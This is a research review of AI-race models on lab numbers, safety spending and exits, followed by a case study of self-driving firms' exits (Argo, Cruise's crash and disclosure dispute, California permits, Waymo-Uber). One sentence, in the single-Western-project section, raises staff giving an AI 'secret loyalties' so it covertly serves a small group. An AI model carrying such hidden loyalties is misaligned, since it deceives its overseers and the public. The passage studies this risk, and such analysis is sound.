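Experiments with this kind of game suggest that a racer's position affects safety, as well as the number of racers. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human players chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind. If companies behave the same way, a firm may be most dangerous in the period before it quits. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the race to more than two companies and uses language models as players. A safe move advances a company by 1 and an unsafe move by 1.5, and the race lasts nine rounds on average. The models played more extreme strategies than people did, so their choices are a poor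 guide to how real firms would respond to another competitor.

### Dearer computing power without any exits

Rising costs can affect safety even if every developer stays in the race. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. A more capable system may be harder to make safe, and the parameter θ measures this as the percentage by which safety falls when performance rises by 1%.

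Suppose safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power used for them. If θ = 2, doubling both amounts of computing power multiplies performance by 1.41 but safety by 0.71. If θ = 0.5, the same doubling multiplies safety by 1.19. In this example, expensive chips therefore make the race safer when θ is above 1 and more dangerous when it is below 1.

Jensen and colleagues also asked what happens if one developer gets computing power more cheaply than the rest, as AI labs backed by cloud companies already do. A modest discount can make a disaster more likely, because the favoured developer competes harder and its rivals may cut corners to keep up. A very large discount makes a disaster very unlikely, because the others can no longer compete and the favoured developer can spend freely on safety. This result assumes that the prize is fixed. If a more capable system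 is worth more to its owner, a developer without rivals still has a reason to hurry.

They give self-driving cars as a case where θ may be low or even negative, since people are unlikely to buy one unless it is both capable and safe. But they add that a company can let the car drive on city streets as well as highways, which makes the same level of safety harder to reach. The company may then face the trade-off again each time it expands its service.

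### What happens when the number of labs changes

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives the most explicit figures for different numbers of AI labs. The model covers a "takeoff" period, from when AI automates machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. Slower progress leaves more time for safety research, but a lab that arrives later is less likely to win the commercial prize.

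A lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the danger by more than a certain hurdle:

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of labs and r is the rate at which they discount future profits, 0.25% a month. κ measures how much arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. The first term grows with N because each lab considers only its own share of the danger it adds by hurrying. The second grows with N because each new rival is one more lab from which a lab could take the prize.

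| Labs | Hurdle, % a month | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| 3 under a common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These percentages are more useful for comparison than as forecasts, because Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set κ so that three labs would spend half their computing power on capability research. Going from three labs to two lowers the risk by 22 percentage points, while a common speed limit for all three lowers it by 69. Halving κ with three labs lowers the risk to 49%, a slightly larger drop than removing a lab gives. Goldstein and Salib's fast followers might lower κ, because being first is worth less if others can soon copy the result.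 If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and the labs in Gan's model would slow to the pace they keep under the common speed limit.

A smaller field also makes one lab's restraint more likely to spread. In a race among N labs, when one lab slows down a little, its rivals slow too if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times the value that each lab keeps whether or not it wins. With two labs, this condition always holds. With three, the prize must be worth more than three times that value, and with five, more than 15 times.

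Gan assumes that each lab brings its own computing power, so when a lab leaves, its chips leave the race too. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, instead divide a fixed pool of resources among the firms, which is closer to what happens when the remaining firms take over a failed firm's staff and data centres. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks.) They too find that more firms mean more danger, because the firms then spend more of the pool on speed and less on safety.

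Firms continue to race when their number exceeds a critical value, even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it was in the race, so it might as well try to win. On this account, fear of catastrophe gives a firm no reason to exit. Giving each firm more resources makes a catastrophe less likely below the critical number and more likely above it. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

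But in the model, adding a public developer that put safety ahead of speed could lead private firms to be more careful.

### Leaders that stop or slow down

In the models described so far, developers choose their safety or speed once. In two papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, firms respond to each other as the race goes on. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), each of two firms develops its technology until it decides to stop for good, then keeps earning money from what it has built. A developer that gave up frontier research but kept selling its older models would be in much the same position.

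The two firms always take the technology at least as far as a monopolist would. If each can immediately see when the other stops, they go no further than a firm would if it always believed its rival was about to stop. In several versions of the model, these lower and upper limits are close together, so a monopolist would go nearly as far as two rivals that watch each other well. The upper limit also holds for more than two firms. In this setting, the number of developers matters less than how quickly they can see what the others are doing.

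If firms are slow to learn of a rival's decision, both may race until a disaster occurs. They may also do so if each thinks the other will probably never stop. Faster detection does not always help, because it may lead a firm that would have stopped at once to wait for its rival to stop first.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that can pause and start again. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and danger arises only when the leading firm's technology gets ahead of it. The leader can use its lead to pace itself, going a certain distance past the safe level and then pausing until either safety knowledge or its rival catches up. When the danger is low, both firms race because neither has reason to hold back. At intermediate levels, both racing and pacing are stable. When the danger is high, racing is no longer stable. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide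 new capabilities for a while, since a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

The apparent contradiction with Armstrong and colleagues on information comes from the difference in settings. Their teams choose once, so they can use information only to decide how far to cut safety, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms act continually, so a firm can use information to reward another's restraint. Fudenberg and Koh's setting is more realistic for AI labs, which make such decisions many times.

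Jensen and colleagues describe work by Stafford and Trager in which a leader with a large enough lead benefits from sharing some of its technology with the laggard if the laggard quits the race in return. This is one of the few models in which an exit is part of a bargain over safety.

### The proposal for a single Western project

With only one developer, nearly all the racing in these models disappears. In Gan's formula, a lone lab faces the same hurdle that a common rule would set. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively concludes that merging Western development into one project would not be a good idea. Forethought, a research organisation, calls the piece a rough research note and stresses how uncertain the answer is.

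It accepts that a merger would reduce racing among Western companies, though teams inside the project might still compete and regulation could achieve some of the same reduction. A merger would also remove benefits of competition. Companies examine one another's systems, publish safety research to look more responsible, and build safer products if customers want them and can tell which products are safer. The formal models hardly include these benefits, apart from Jensen and colleagues' remark about car buyers.

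Merging American AI projects could either ease or intensify the race with China. If American companies pooled their computing power, they might build a lead large enough to let them slow down later. But China might respond with a merger of its own or try harder to steal the technology, and a project that politicians had justified as a way to beat China would be hard to pause. The effect on security is just as unclear, because a single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but would also be a more tempting target.

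Forethought worries most that a single project would concentrate power. The project would have no rival with both the expertise and the incentive to expose misconduct. Its staff could more easily give the AI secret loyalties, so that it covertly served a small group. It would also have less reason to sell its best systems to everyone else. The government could impose checks and balances, but Forethought notes that these would depend on policy, which is easier to reverse than competitive pressure.

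The race models cannot settle this disagreement, because they assume that a developer knows how dangerous its system is and wants to avoid a disaster. In these models, a monopolist that misjudged or hid the danger would look as safe as a careful one. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) discusses a project run jointly by several governments, but Forethought does not currently plan to pursue this research further.

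### When exit is a choice

Nearly all these models take the number of racers as given. Jensen and colleagues note that developers in their model cannot enter or leave the race, and suggest that others add this option. Real firms do choose whether to enter or leave, and their reasons affect how safe the remaining race is.

Cost is one of those reasons, and a cost increase that drives some firms out also changes conditions for those that stay. If costs rise because chips are more expensive, the remaining firms also get less computing power per dollar, which can make them more or less careful depending on θ. So the difference between the five-team and three-team rows in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model overstates or understates the effect of a shakeout, depending on its cause.

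The effect of an exit also depends on which lab leaves. Suppose three labs have independent chances of 5%, 5% and 20% of causing a disaster, for a total risk of 28%. If the riskiest lab quits, the total falls to 10%. If one of the careful labs quits, the total falls only to 24%, and it could rise if the risky lab hired the departing engineers and used them to go faster. A lab that spends heavily on precautions and earns less as a result may well be the first to run out of money.

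New firms can also enter. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models firms that choose when to deploy their AI. The advantage of moving first can make them deploy too early, especially if their technologies are similar and therefore likely to share faults. But firms may also wait to learn from rivals' experience, so that too few enter.

Fudenberg and Koh's pacing result does not account for newcomers. In their model, the leader can pause because it can see its only rival, and that rival would lose everything in the same disaster. If two leading labs paused for a year, a lab one year behind would catch up, and the leaders could keep pausing only if that lab agreed to pause too.

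## Firms that left the autonomous-vehicle race

The self-driving industry has a record of which firms quit, how much they had spent and where their engineers went. Seven of its main exits happened between December 2020 and December 2024.

| Date | Developer | Form of exit | Money | Where staff and technology went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Uber's self-driving unit | Sale to Aurora | Uber also invested $400 million in Aurora | Aurora |
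| December 2020 | Ike, a truck start-up | Sale to Nuro | Price not public | Nuro |
| March 2021 | Voyage, a robotaxi start-up | Sale to Cruise | Price not public | Cruise |
| April 2021 | Lyft's self-driving unit | Sale to Toyota | Toyota paid $550 million | Toyota's software subsidiary, Woven Planet |
| October 2022 | Argo AI | Closure | Ford had invested about $3 billion and wrote off $2.7 billion | Job offers from Ford and Volkswagen for many staff |
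| February 2024 | Apple's car project | Closure | Apple published no figure | Partly to Apple's AI projects |
| December 2024 | Cruise | End of General Motors' (GM's) funding for robotaxis | GM had invested $10 billion | GM's driver-assistance teams |

Amazon's purchase of Zoox in 2020 is not in the table because Zoox kept developing its system under the new owner.

The sums measure different things. Lyft received money for its unit, while Uber gave Aurora its unit and $400 million in exchange for Aurora shares. The Ford and GM figures are what the parent companies invested over several years, and neither found a buyer. Apple never announced a car, and press reports revealed the end of its project.

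### Argo AI

Ford began backing Argo AI in 2017, and Volkswagen later became a co-owner. By July 2022 Argo had more than 2,000 workers, according to Fortune (2022). That October, on the day Ford published its third-quarter results, Argo's owners announced they were closing it.

Ford explained its decision by saying that profitable Level 4 driving would take longer and need more capital than it had thought, according to MarketBeat's *Ford Motor Q3 2022 Earnings Call Transcript*. A Level 2 car steers and brakes while the driver watches the road, and a Level 3 car drives itself in certain conditions but may ask the driver to take over. A Level 4 car needs no driver within its approved area, so a robotaxi has to reach that level. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, told investors that companies had put an estimated $100 billion or more into the technology, but none had found a profitable business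 at scale, as the student journalism site CUNY reported at the time.

Ford moved the money to Level 2 and Level 3 systems that its own engineers were building, as DBusiness' *Ford Posts Q3 Loss, Refocuses Capital Spending for Advanced Driving Systems* reported. Ford could sell these as features of ordinary cars within a few years. Volkswagen also kept working on automated driving, through other projects and partners.

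The $2.7 billion write-down was an accounting entry that lowered Argo's value on Ford's books. Ford had already spent the cash. The entry turned what would have been a profitable quarter into a net loss of $827 million, but Ford could have paid for Argo for several more years. In the same quarter it generated $3.6 billion in free cash flow, held nearly $50 billion in cash and available credit, and raised its profit forecast for the year.

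But Ford wanted the money for electric vehicles. It was aiming to make them at a rate of two million a year by 2026 and was building battery plants in Tennessee and Kentucky. Lienert and White (2022), reporting for Reuters, attributed the decision to the pressure that the cost of electric vehicles was putting on carmakers.

Argo also looked for new investors, at a bad time, and found none. Shares in Aurora had fallen by about 80% that year, and Intel had just listed its driver-assistance business, Mobileye, at less than half the value it had reportedly hoped for. With the same costs, Argo might have found a backer in 2021. Its closure is therefore evidence about how long investors will wait as well as about how much self-driving costs. The friction Brooke describes between Argo's two owners may have made it harder for them to wait.

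GM faced similar costs that month but decided to put more money into Cruise. Lienert and White called the two decisions a sharp contrast.

### Cruise before the crash

In March 2016, GM announced that it would buy Cruise Automation, a San Francisco start-up founded in 2013, and run it as an independent unit (GM, 2016). Press reports put the price at just over $1 billion, but four months later GM's finance chief said the company had paid $581 million in cash and shares. Primack (2016), in *More on What GM Paid To Buy Cruise Automation*, attributed the gap to GM's narrow definition of the deal's value.

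The purchase price was a small part of what GM eventually spent on Cruise. GM once planned for Cruise to earn $1 billion a year by 2025, according to ABC News' *GM to retreat from robotaxis*. GM (2025) reported that Cruise had an operating loss of $3.5 billion on revenue of $102 million in 2023, and a loss of $3.0 billion on revenue of $257 million in 2024. When GM combined its divisions' accounts for 2024, it cancelled $256 million of automotive revenue as internal, so Cruise seems to have earned almost nothing that year from customers outside GM.

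In August 2023, the CPUC allowed Cruise to run a paid service at all hours. Within days, Cruise cars had blocked emergency responders and frozen at junctions, and one had collided with a fire engine, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Cruise agreed with the DMV to halve its fleet.

### The crash and the disputed disclosure

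At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a Cruise car and drove off. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her. After stopping, it tried to pull over with the woman still underneath and moved about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour. She was seriously injured.

The car's software had classified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over. A frontal impact would have called for an emergency stop. The software also failed to recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane. An engineering firm hired by Cruise identified both errors, and Cruise published the results with a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

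On 24 October 2023, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers without a driver and to test without one, citing both unsafe vehicles and misrepresentation of safety information. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver. Cruise staff had met the DMV the day after the crash. According to the *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (California DMV, 2023), they showed a video that ended when the car first stopped and did not disclose that the car had moved again, dragging the pedestrian. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency, asked for the rest of the footage and received it on 13 October.

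Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 people and reviewed over 200,000 documents. It concluded that Cruise had played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that included the dragging, and that poor internet connections had probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing it properly. It found no proof that Cruise's staff had meant to mislead regulators in those meetings. But more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the meetings, and those who briefed officials never mentioned it aloud. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators.

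Cruise paid for the review, which is a reason for caution about the review's finding on intent, although the rest of it is critical of the company. The two accounts differ mainly on what the video showed in the meeting, but in both, nobody at Cruise told the DMV what had happened.

In November 2024 Cruise also admitted giving a false written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise was charged with intending to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. Prosecutors agreed to drop the case after three years if Cruise kept to the terms. The admission does not settle what the DMV saw on 3 October, but it makes an innocent explanation of Cruise's overall conduct less convincing.

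### Why GM stopped paying

After the suspension, Cruise took its cars off the road nationwide. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, nine other leaders left in December, and the company laid off a quarter of its workforce. GM kept funding Cruise, giving it another $850 million in June 2024, enough to last into early 2025, according to Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra*. Cruise resumed driving in Dallas and Houston with safety drivers, and GM looked for outside investors.

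On 10 December 2024, GM gave up on Cruise's robotaxi business. GM (2024) cited the "considerable time and resources that would be needed to scale the business" and growing competition. It planned to combine Cruise's engineers with its own and work on driver assistance for personal cars, with full autonomy as a later goal. GM's finance chief, Paul Jacobson, said on a call with analysts that the company had invested $10 billion and that none of the options it had discussed with investors served its shareholders. S&P Global reported that GM was spending about $2 billion a year on Cruise and expected to cut that by more than half.

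Neither the cost nor the crash alone was enough to make GM stop. GM knew in 2022 that Cruise was losing billions of dollars and increased its investment anyway. It also funded Cruise for more than 13 months after the suspension.

The crash hurt Cruise by delaying it. Cruise used $2.2 billion of cash in its operations in 2024, a year when it had no driverless service. To get back to where it had been in September 2023, it would have had to satisfy regulators and rebuild its leadership while Waymo was expanding. The penalties were small. GM's *Form 10-K* lists fines of $112,500 from the CPUC and $1.5 million from NHTSA, and a $500,000 payment in the criminal case, which together equal about six hours of Cruise's operating losses in 2024.

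GM also had other uses for the money that Cruise needed. It expected to spend $10 billion to $11 billion on plants, equipment and battery ventures in 2025. Spending on Super Cruise, its driver-assistance system, improved a product that GM already offered on more than 20 models, whereas Cruise still needed several more years of funding before GM could tell whether the business would work.

Most plausibly, the cost made GM's support fragile, the crash delayed the expected return, and driver assistance gave GM a cheaper way to use the same engineers. GM's announcement does not mention the crash, but companies write such announcements for shareholders, and capital discipline is a more comfortable explanation than a subsidiary losing its regulator's trust. Argo closed without a comparable scandal, so Ford's decision suggests that cost and delay alone could lead a carmaker to withdraw. GM might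 therefore have left eventually without the crash, though nobody can say how much later.

### What California's permits count

California's list of companies with permits to test self-driving cars includes many more firms than company histories, which cover only firms that somebody wrote about. The list also goes back to the years when the industry had the most companies.

Sources disagree about the peak number of permits for testing with a safety driver. The State Assembly's paper gives 58, and dot.LA gives the same figure for 2020. The DMV itself announced higher counts of 62 companies in February 2019 (California DMV, 2019) and 64 a year later (California DMV, 2020). Streetsblog California counted 65 in December 2019, so the peak was at least 65. The Assembly's 58 is probably a later figure that people have repeated as the maximum.

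The number then fell every year until 2025. The table also draws on CollisionWeek's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Reported Nearly 2 Million Test Miles in California* (2021) for 2021, Self Drive News' *California Autonomous Vehicle Testing Reaches New Milestone* for 2023, and the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Report a Record 9 Million Test Miles* (2024) for 2024 and *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) for January 2025. The test miles are for the latest year companies had reported, which runs from December to November.

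| Date of count | Permits to test with a driver | Permits to test without a driver | Test miles, millions | Holders that did no testing in the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 62 | 1 | 2.05 | – |
| February 2020 | 64 | 1 | 2.88 | 24 |
| February 2021 | 55 | 6 | nearly 2 | 33 |
| Early 2022 | 50 | 7 | 4.1 | – |
| Early 2023 | 43 | 7 | 5.7 | 22 |
| February 2024 | 38 | 6 | 9.07 | 18 |
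| January 2025 | 31 | 6 | 4.50 | 20 |
| June 2026 | 36 | 6 | more than 9 | – |
| October–November 2026 | 26 | 6 | – | – |

Between early 2020 and early 2024, the number of permit holders fell by two fifths while test mileage tripled. That resembles a shakeout, though test miles are an input to the business rather than a product.

The second column shows that one company could test without a driver in early 2020, and six or seven have been able to ever since. Most of the firms that dropped off the list had never reached that stage, though Cruise had. The number of firms near the front of the race therefore rose and then held steady while the total more than halved.

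This smaller group of six driverless testers appears to be the same in California's permit lists of March 2025 (California DMV, 2025) and November 2026, although two of the companies seem to have changed their names. AutoMo USA has the same approved streets, hours and speed limits that Baidu's Apollo had, and Tensor Auto has the same ones that AutoX had.

California's list of permit holders overstates the number of active developers, because a permit allows a company to test but does not require it to. In the year to November 2019, 36 of the companies that filed reports drove in autonomous mode on the state's roads and 24 did not. The following year, 30 did and 33 did not. In the year to November 2024, the DMV counted 20 permit holders that did no testing. If all 20 were among the 31 companies that still held permits in January 2025, only 11 of the 31 were active.

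Tesla has a California testing permit, but by early 2026 it had logged no autonomous test miles with the state since 2019 and only 562 since 2016, according to Mexico Business News' *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles*. Nvidia and Qualcomm, which sell chips to other developers, also have permits. The State Assembly says the Chinese company Pony.ai moved its operations out of California, but it was still on the list of permit holders in October 2026.

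Test mileage is far more concentrated than permits. In the year to November 2021, Waymo drove 2.3 million of the 4.1 million test miles and Cruise drove more than 882,000, according to dot.LA. Two of the 50 companies therefore drove over three quarters of the miles.

The list leaves out some autonomous-vehicle work. Companies do not have to report testing on private roads, in other states or in simulation, and they do not need a permit to test systems below Level 3. Cruise's 2024 work in Texas would not appear. Most work by truck developers would also be missing, because California did not allow driverless technology on heavy vehicles until April 2026. Kodiak, which builds self-driving trucks, was not on the list in March 2025 but was by October 2026.

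California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) counted more than nine million test miles in the year to November 2025. Test miles exclude those that companies drive under deployment permits, such as Waymo's paid rides, so the fall from 9.07 million to 4.50 million in 2024 overstates any slump. Driverless test miles fell by 83% that year, presumably in part because Cruise's permits were suspended. A shift by Waymo from testing to paid service may explain some of the rest.

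The California permit list is the best record of smaller exits in 2025 and 2026. Cruise was among the 31 names MOVEMNT published in early 2025 but was gone by 4 March. Over the following 19 months, nine more companies dropped off: Beep, Black Sesame, Mobileye, Motional, Nullmax, Saif, Telenav, Valeo and XMotors.ai. Five others joined. Each of the nine would need checking before being counted as an exit, because a company can give up its California permit and continue elsewhere. Mobileye, for instance, is an Israeli company that supplies carmakers around the world.

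The fall from 36 permits in June 2026 to 26 in October is harder to interpret. Some companies may have given up unused permits because of the stricter rules that took effect in April. Part of the fall may also come from an error in the June figure. The Assembly's paper, which gives that figure, dates GM's withdrawal to October 2024, two months early, and gives inconsistent numbers for deployment permits, so its count deserves less weight than the DMV's own list.

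### Who quit, and where their engineers went

Uber and Lyft were the first large companies to leave. They sold rides and could let other firms' driverless cars carry their passengers, as Uber now does. Ike and Voyage, the two start-ups in the table, sold themselves to better-funded developers in the same few months. The carmakers stayed longer, and GM, which had the largest known costs, left last.

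Five of the seven exits were decisions by a parent company with another business to protect, and none of those parents was close to bankruptcy. A start-up that runs out of money has to stop, but Ford, GM and Apple stopped because they preferred to spend the money on something else. This fits poorly with a simple war of attrition between rivals, because a parent company also weighs the project against everything else in its budget. That comparison can change quickly when another product line needs cash.

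A rich parent did not guarantee survival either. Waymo and Zoox have survived with the support of Alphabet and Amazon, while Cruise and Argo had parents that could have kept funding them but chose not to. Carmakers may find it easier to quit because they can sell part of the technology within a year as driver assistance, whereas Alphabet has no cars to put it in. If that is right, an AI developer inside a larger company is more likely to give up frontier training when the parent can buy or license a good enough model for its existing products. Seven firms are far too few to establish this, but it is a pattern to look for.

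The early exits mostly moved engineers and software from one developer to another. Uber's self-driving unit went to Aurora, Lyft's to a Toyota subsidiary now called Woven by Toyota, Ike to Nuro and Voyage to Cruise. Three of those four buyers still had California test permits in October 2026. The later exits moved people out of the race. Argo's staff had the chance to work at Ford or Volkswagen, GM put Cruise's engineers on personal cars, and Apple reassigned part of its team to AI.

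Uber's sale of its self-driving unit and GM's decision to end its robotaxi work each reduced the number of developers by one, but the difference between them matters a good deal for the race models. Much of Uber's effort continued under another name, which is close to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' assumption of a fixed pool of resources. GM's spending of more than $1 billion a year left the race, as Gan's model assumes.

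Voyage's engineers joined Cruise in 2021 because Cruise had far more money. Less than four years later, Cruise lost its parent company's funding, so the merger protected Voyage's work only temporarily.

This evidence comes from a skewed sample. Ford and GM are listed companies that have to publish large losses, so their exits are well documented, whereas not even a price is public for Ike or Voyage. The California list shrank by at least 39 names between its peak and October 2026, and for most of those companies there is no account of why they stopped, whether they ran out of money, failed to make the technology work or never seriously tried. The well-documented exits are also the expensive ones, which will tend to make cost look like the main cause.

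Studying only the firms that left also misses that Waymo, which stayed, faced the same engineering problem and spent billions of dollars before it had much revenue. High costs alone therefore cannot explain why the others quit and Waymo did not. One would need to know what Alphabet expected to earn from Waymo, and when, at the times when Ford and GM were losing patience. Those expectations are not public.

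Some exits have also proved less final than they looked. Volkswagen closed Argo in 2022, but in October 2026 two of its companies, Audi of America and MOIA America, were on California's list of firms permitted to test autonomous vehicles.

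## Partnerships and new entrants in autonomous driving

Most of the self-driving developers that remain after the exits rely on other companies for money, cars, customers or chips. Sherwood News' *Waymo, Lyft, Tesla* (2025) maps these ties among American robotaxi firms. The main exception is Tesla, which makes the car, writes the software, runs the app and manages the fleet. Waymo builds much of its driving technology itself, but it buys cars from Jaguar Land Rover and Zeekr and chose the rental company Avis to manage its fleet in Dallas.

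A partnership can keep the number of developers from falling by supporting one that would otherwise have run out of money. It can also reduce the number by letting a company close its own project and pay to use another developer's system. Which happens depends a good deal on what the partner supplies.

### Money, customers, licences and chips

Hyundai and the parts maker Aptiv set up the developer Motional as a joint venture in 2020. In 2024 Motional suspended its robotaxi service in Las Vegas, where it worked with Uber and Lyft, amid what Sherwood News called funding struggles. Aptiv had decided to stop funding Motional, and Hyundai put in more money. Hyundai's investment kept Motional operating, but Motional now depends on one carmaker's budget, as Cruise did before GM gave up on it.

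Uber supplies passengers to companies that develop self-driving cars. In July 2025 it announced a service, planned for 20,000 vehicles, in which the electric-car maker Lucid builds the cars, Nuro provides the driving system and Uber finds passengers through its app. Nuro began with small delivery vehicles and had no passengers of its own, so the deal spares it the cost of building a ride service. Uber has similar arrangements with Volkswagen for Los Angeles and with Wayve, a British developer, for London. These deals support several independent developers, but they also replace Uber's own development work, which it ended in 2020, leaving it dependent on other companies for driverless cars.

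Wayve also licenses its software to carmakers. In April 2025 Nissan announced that it would use Wayve's software in its driver-assistance system from the 2027 financial year. Such licences let developers that are behind in self-driving earn money from systems that still need a human driver. Nuro has moved from running its own vehicles to licensing its system. But a carmaker that licenses another company's software has less reason to keep a full development team, so one successful licensor may replace several in-house projects. Ford and GM instead brought driver assistance in-house.

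Nvidia sells chips to competing developers, including both Zoox and Hyundai in 2025. Sherwood News did not include Nvidia on its map because it did not count these relationships as direct partnerships. A shared supplier spreads the cost of designing a driving computer over many developers, which lowers each one's fixed cost. Of the four arrangements, this one is the least likely to replace a developer, unless Nvidia starts selling a complete driving system.

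### Waymo and Uber

Waymo sued Uber in 2017, alleging that Uber's self-driving unit had used Waymo's trade secrets, and the two settled the next year. Uber had sold that unit by the time the companies announced a partnership in May 2023. Liedtke (2023), in *Waymo, Uber set aside past rift to team up on self-driving taxis*, still described their dispute as bitter.

Waymo and Uber's deal began in Phoenix, where Waymo had carried paying passengers since 2020. Waymo (2023) promised a set number of cars for rides and food deliveries through Uber's apps, and riders could still use Waymo's own app. Rides on Uber started that October. Customers who requested an ordinary Uber might be offered a Waymo, which they could then confirm (Waymo, 2023). An Uber spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the arrangement reached just over a dozen vehicles.

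Uber and Waymo made a much larger commitment in September 2024, when they announced that Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta would be available only through Uber. BNN Bloomberg's *Uber, Waymo Expand Driverless Rides to Austin, Atlanta* (2024) reports that Uber would dispatch, clean and repair the cars, Waymo would run the driving system and help riders and stranded cars, and the fleet would grow to hundreds. Waymo could enter two cities without finding its own customers or building its own depots, and Uber gained exclusive access to the leading robotaxi firm's cars there.

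The Austin service opened in March 2025. Waymo was then giving 200,000 paid rides a week, up from about 10,000 two years earlier, according to Fortune (2025). Within a month, Waymo's cars were providing roughly a fifth of Uber's rides in Austin, according to Sherwood News. In May, Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said that the roughly 100 Waymos there were completing more trips than 99% of the city's human drivers. The Atlanta service opened in June.

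After that, Waymo stopped adding cities to Uber. By July 2026 it had launched in six more on its own app, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo explores options to leave Uber robotaxi deal*. The Phoenix contract expired in May 2026, and riders noticed the cars were gone from Uber before either company mentioned it. *Waymo and Uber quietly part ways in Phoenix* (Popa, 2026) reported that both companies confirmed the split on 29 June. Waymo put the cars back into its own Phoenix fleet. Uber told reporters it would bring another developer to the city, according to Insurance Journal's *Uber and Waymo End Robotaxi Deal in Phoenix* (2026).

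In July, Uber confirmed that Waymo had given notice in the other two cities, Austin and Atlanta. Uber's shares fell more than 4% that day to under $66 (Popa, 2026, *Waymo to end Uber exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta*). Waymo plans to open its own app in both cities in January 2028, and Uber may then offer other developers' cars there. The existing cars stay on Uber until at least May 2028, so passengers should find Waymos on both apps for some months. Some headlines overstated the change by saying Waymo was cutting ties altogether.

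Waymo and Uber had been quarrelling over how to run their shared service. According to IT之家's *Waymo计划独立进入两地Robotaxi市场，放弃与Uber合作* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Financial Times' reporting, Waymo objected to the routes Uber planned and to how clean Uber kept the cars, while Uber complained that Waymo restricted how it could deploy them. People familiar with the matter blamed Uber's routing when a group of Waymos got lost in Atlanta in May. Uber had written to Waymo about cars illegally passing school buses. These accounts come from unnamed people with an interest in the dispute, so it is unclear who was at fault. But the complaints make sense given that, under the contract, Waymo drives the cars and Uber cleans and dispatches them, which lets each company damage the other's reputation.

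Uber and Waymo also lobbied against each other. In New Jersey, Uber proposed that human drivers should provide at least 85% of the trips on any platform offering robotaxis during a three-year trial. This would have protected Uber's platform from Waymo's, which has no human drivers. Waymo favoured high licence fees for new operators of autonomous vehicles. The fees would have cost Waymo very little relative to Alphabet's money, but might have kept out the smaller developers that Uber was courting.

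Slashdot's *Waymo Cuts Ties With Uber, Will Serve Riders Directly* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg interview in which Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, gave the company's reasons for ending the partnership with Uber. She said Waymo took partners early on because it lacked scale, and now wants its own relationship with riders. She called trying to get a Waymo through Uber "a little bit of a crapshoot".

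Her explanation fits the dates. Waymo was giving perhaps 10,000 rides a week when it signed the Phoenix deal, and more than 500,000 when it gave notice in Austin and Atlanta. It needed Uber's customers far less by 2026 than in 2023, while Uber needed driverless cars as much as ever. A partnership between rivals lasts while each has something the other can't easily get elsewhere, and Waymo found other ways to reach riders before Uber found another supplier of the same quality.

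Alphabet funded Waymo throughout, so the partnership with Uber did not decide whether Waymo survived. It may have done more for Waymo's competitors. A platform that depends on one supplier, particularly one with its own app, has a strong reason to keep other suppliers in business, and Transport Topics reports that Uber has been investing in other robotaxi companies as well as partnering with them. The free-entry model does not include a customer that supports competing suppliers in this way. It is unclear how long Uber can keep doing so, since it had its first full year of profit only recently and its shares had lost almost a fifth of their value in 2026 by the time of the July report.

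### New money and cheaper entry

Investors also came back. In early 2026 Waymo raised $16 billion, more than GM had put into Cruise in total, at a valuation of $126 billion. Wayve and Waabi, a Canadian company that started with self-driving trucks, each raised about $1 billion or a little more, and Uber committed money to both.

Most of these firms are not new. Wayve was founded in 2017 and Nuro in 2016, so both were already operating when California's permit list was longest. Waabi is the exception. Raquel Urtasun, the former chief scientist of Uber's self-driving unit, founded it in 2021, a few months after the unit was sold. An exit can also free people to start new companies. Overall, though, 2026 brought new money to surviving firms more than it brought new competitors.

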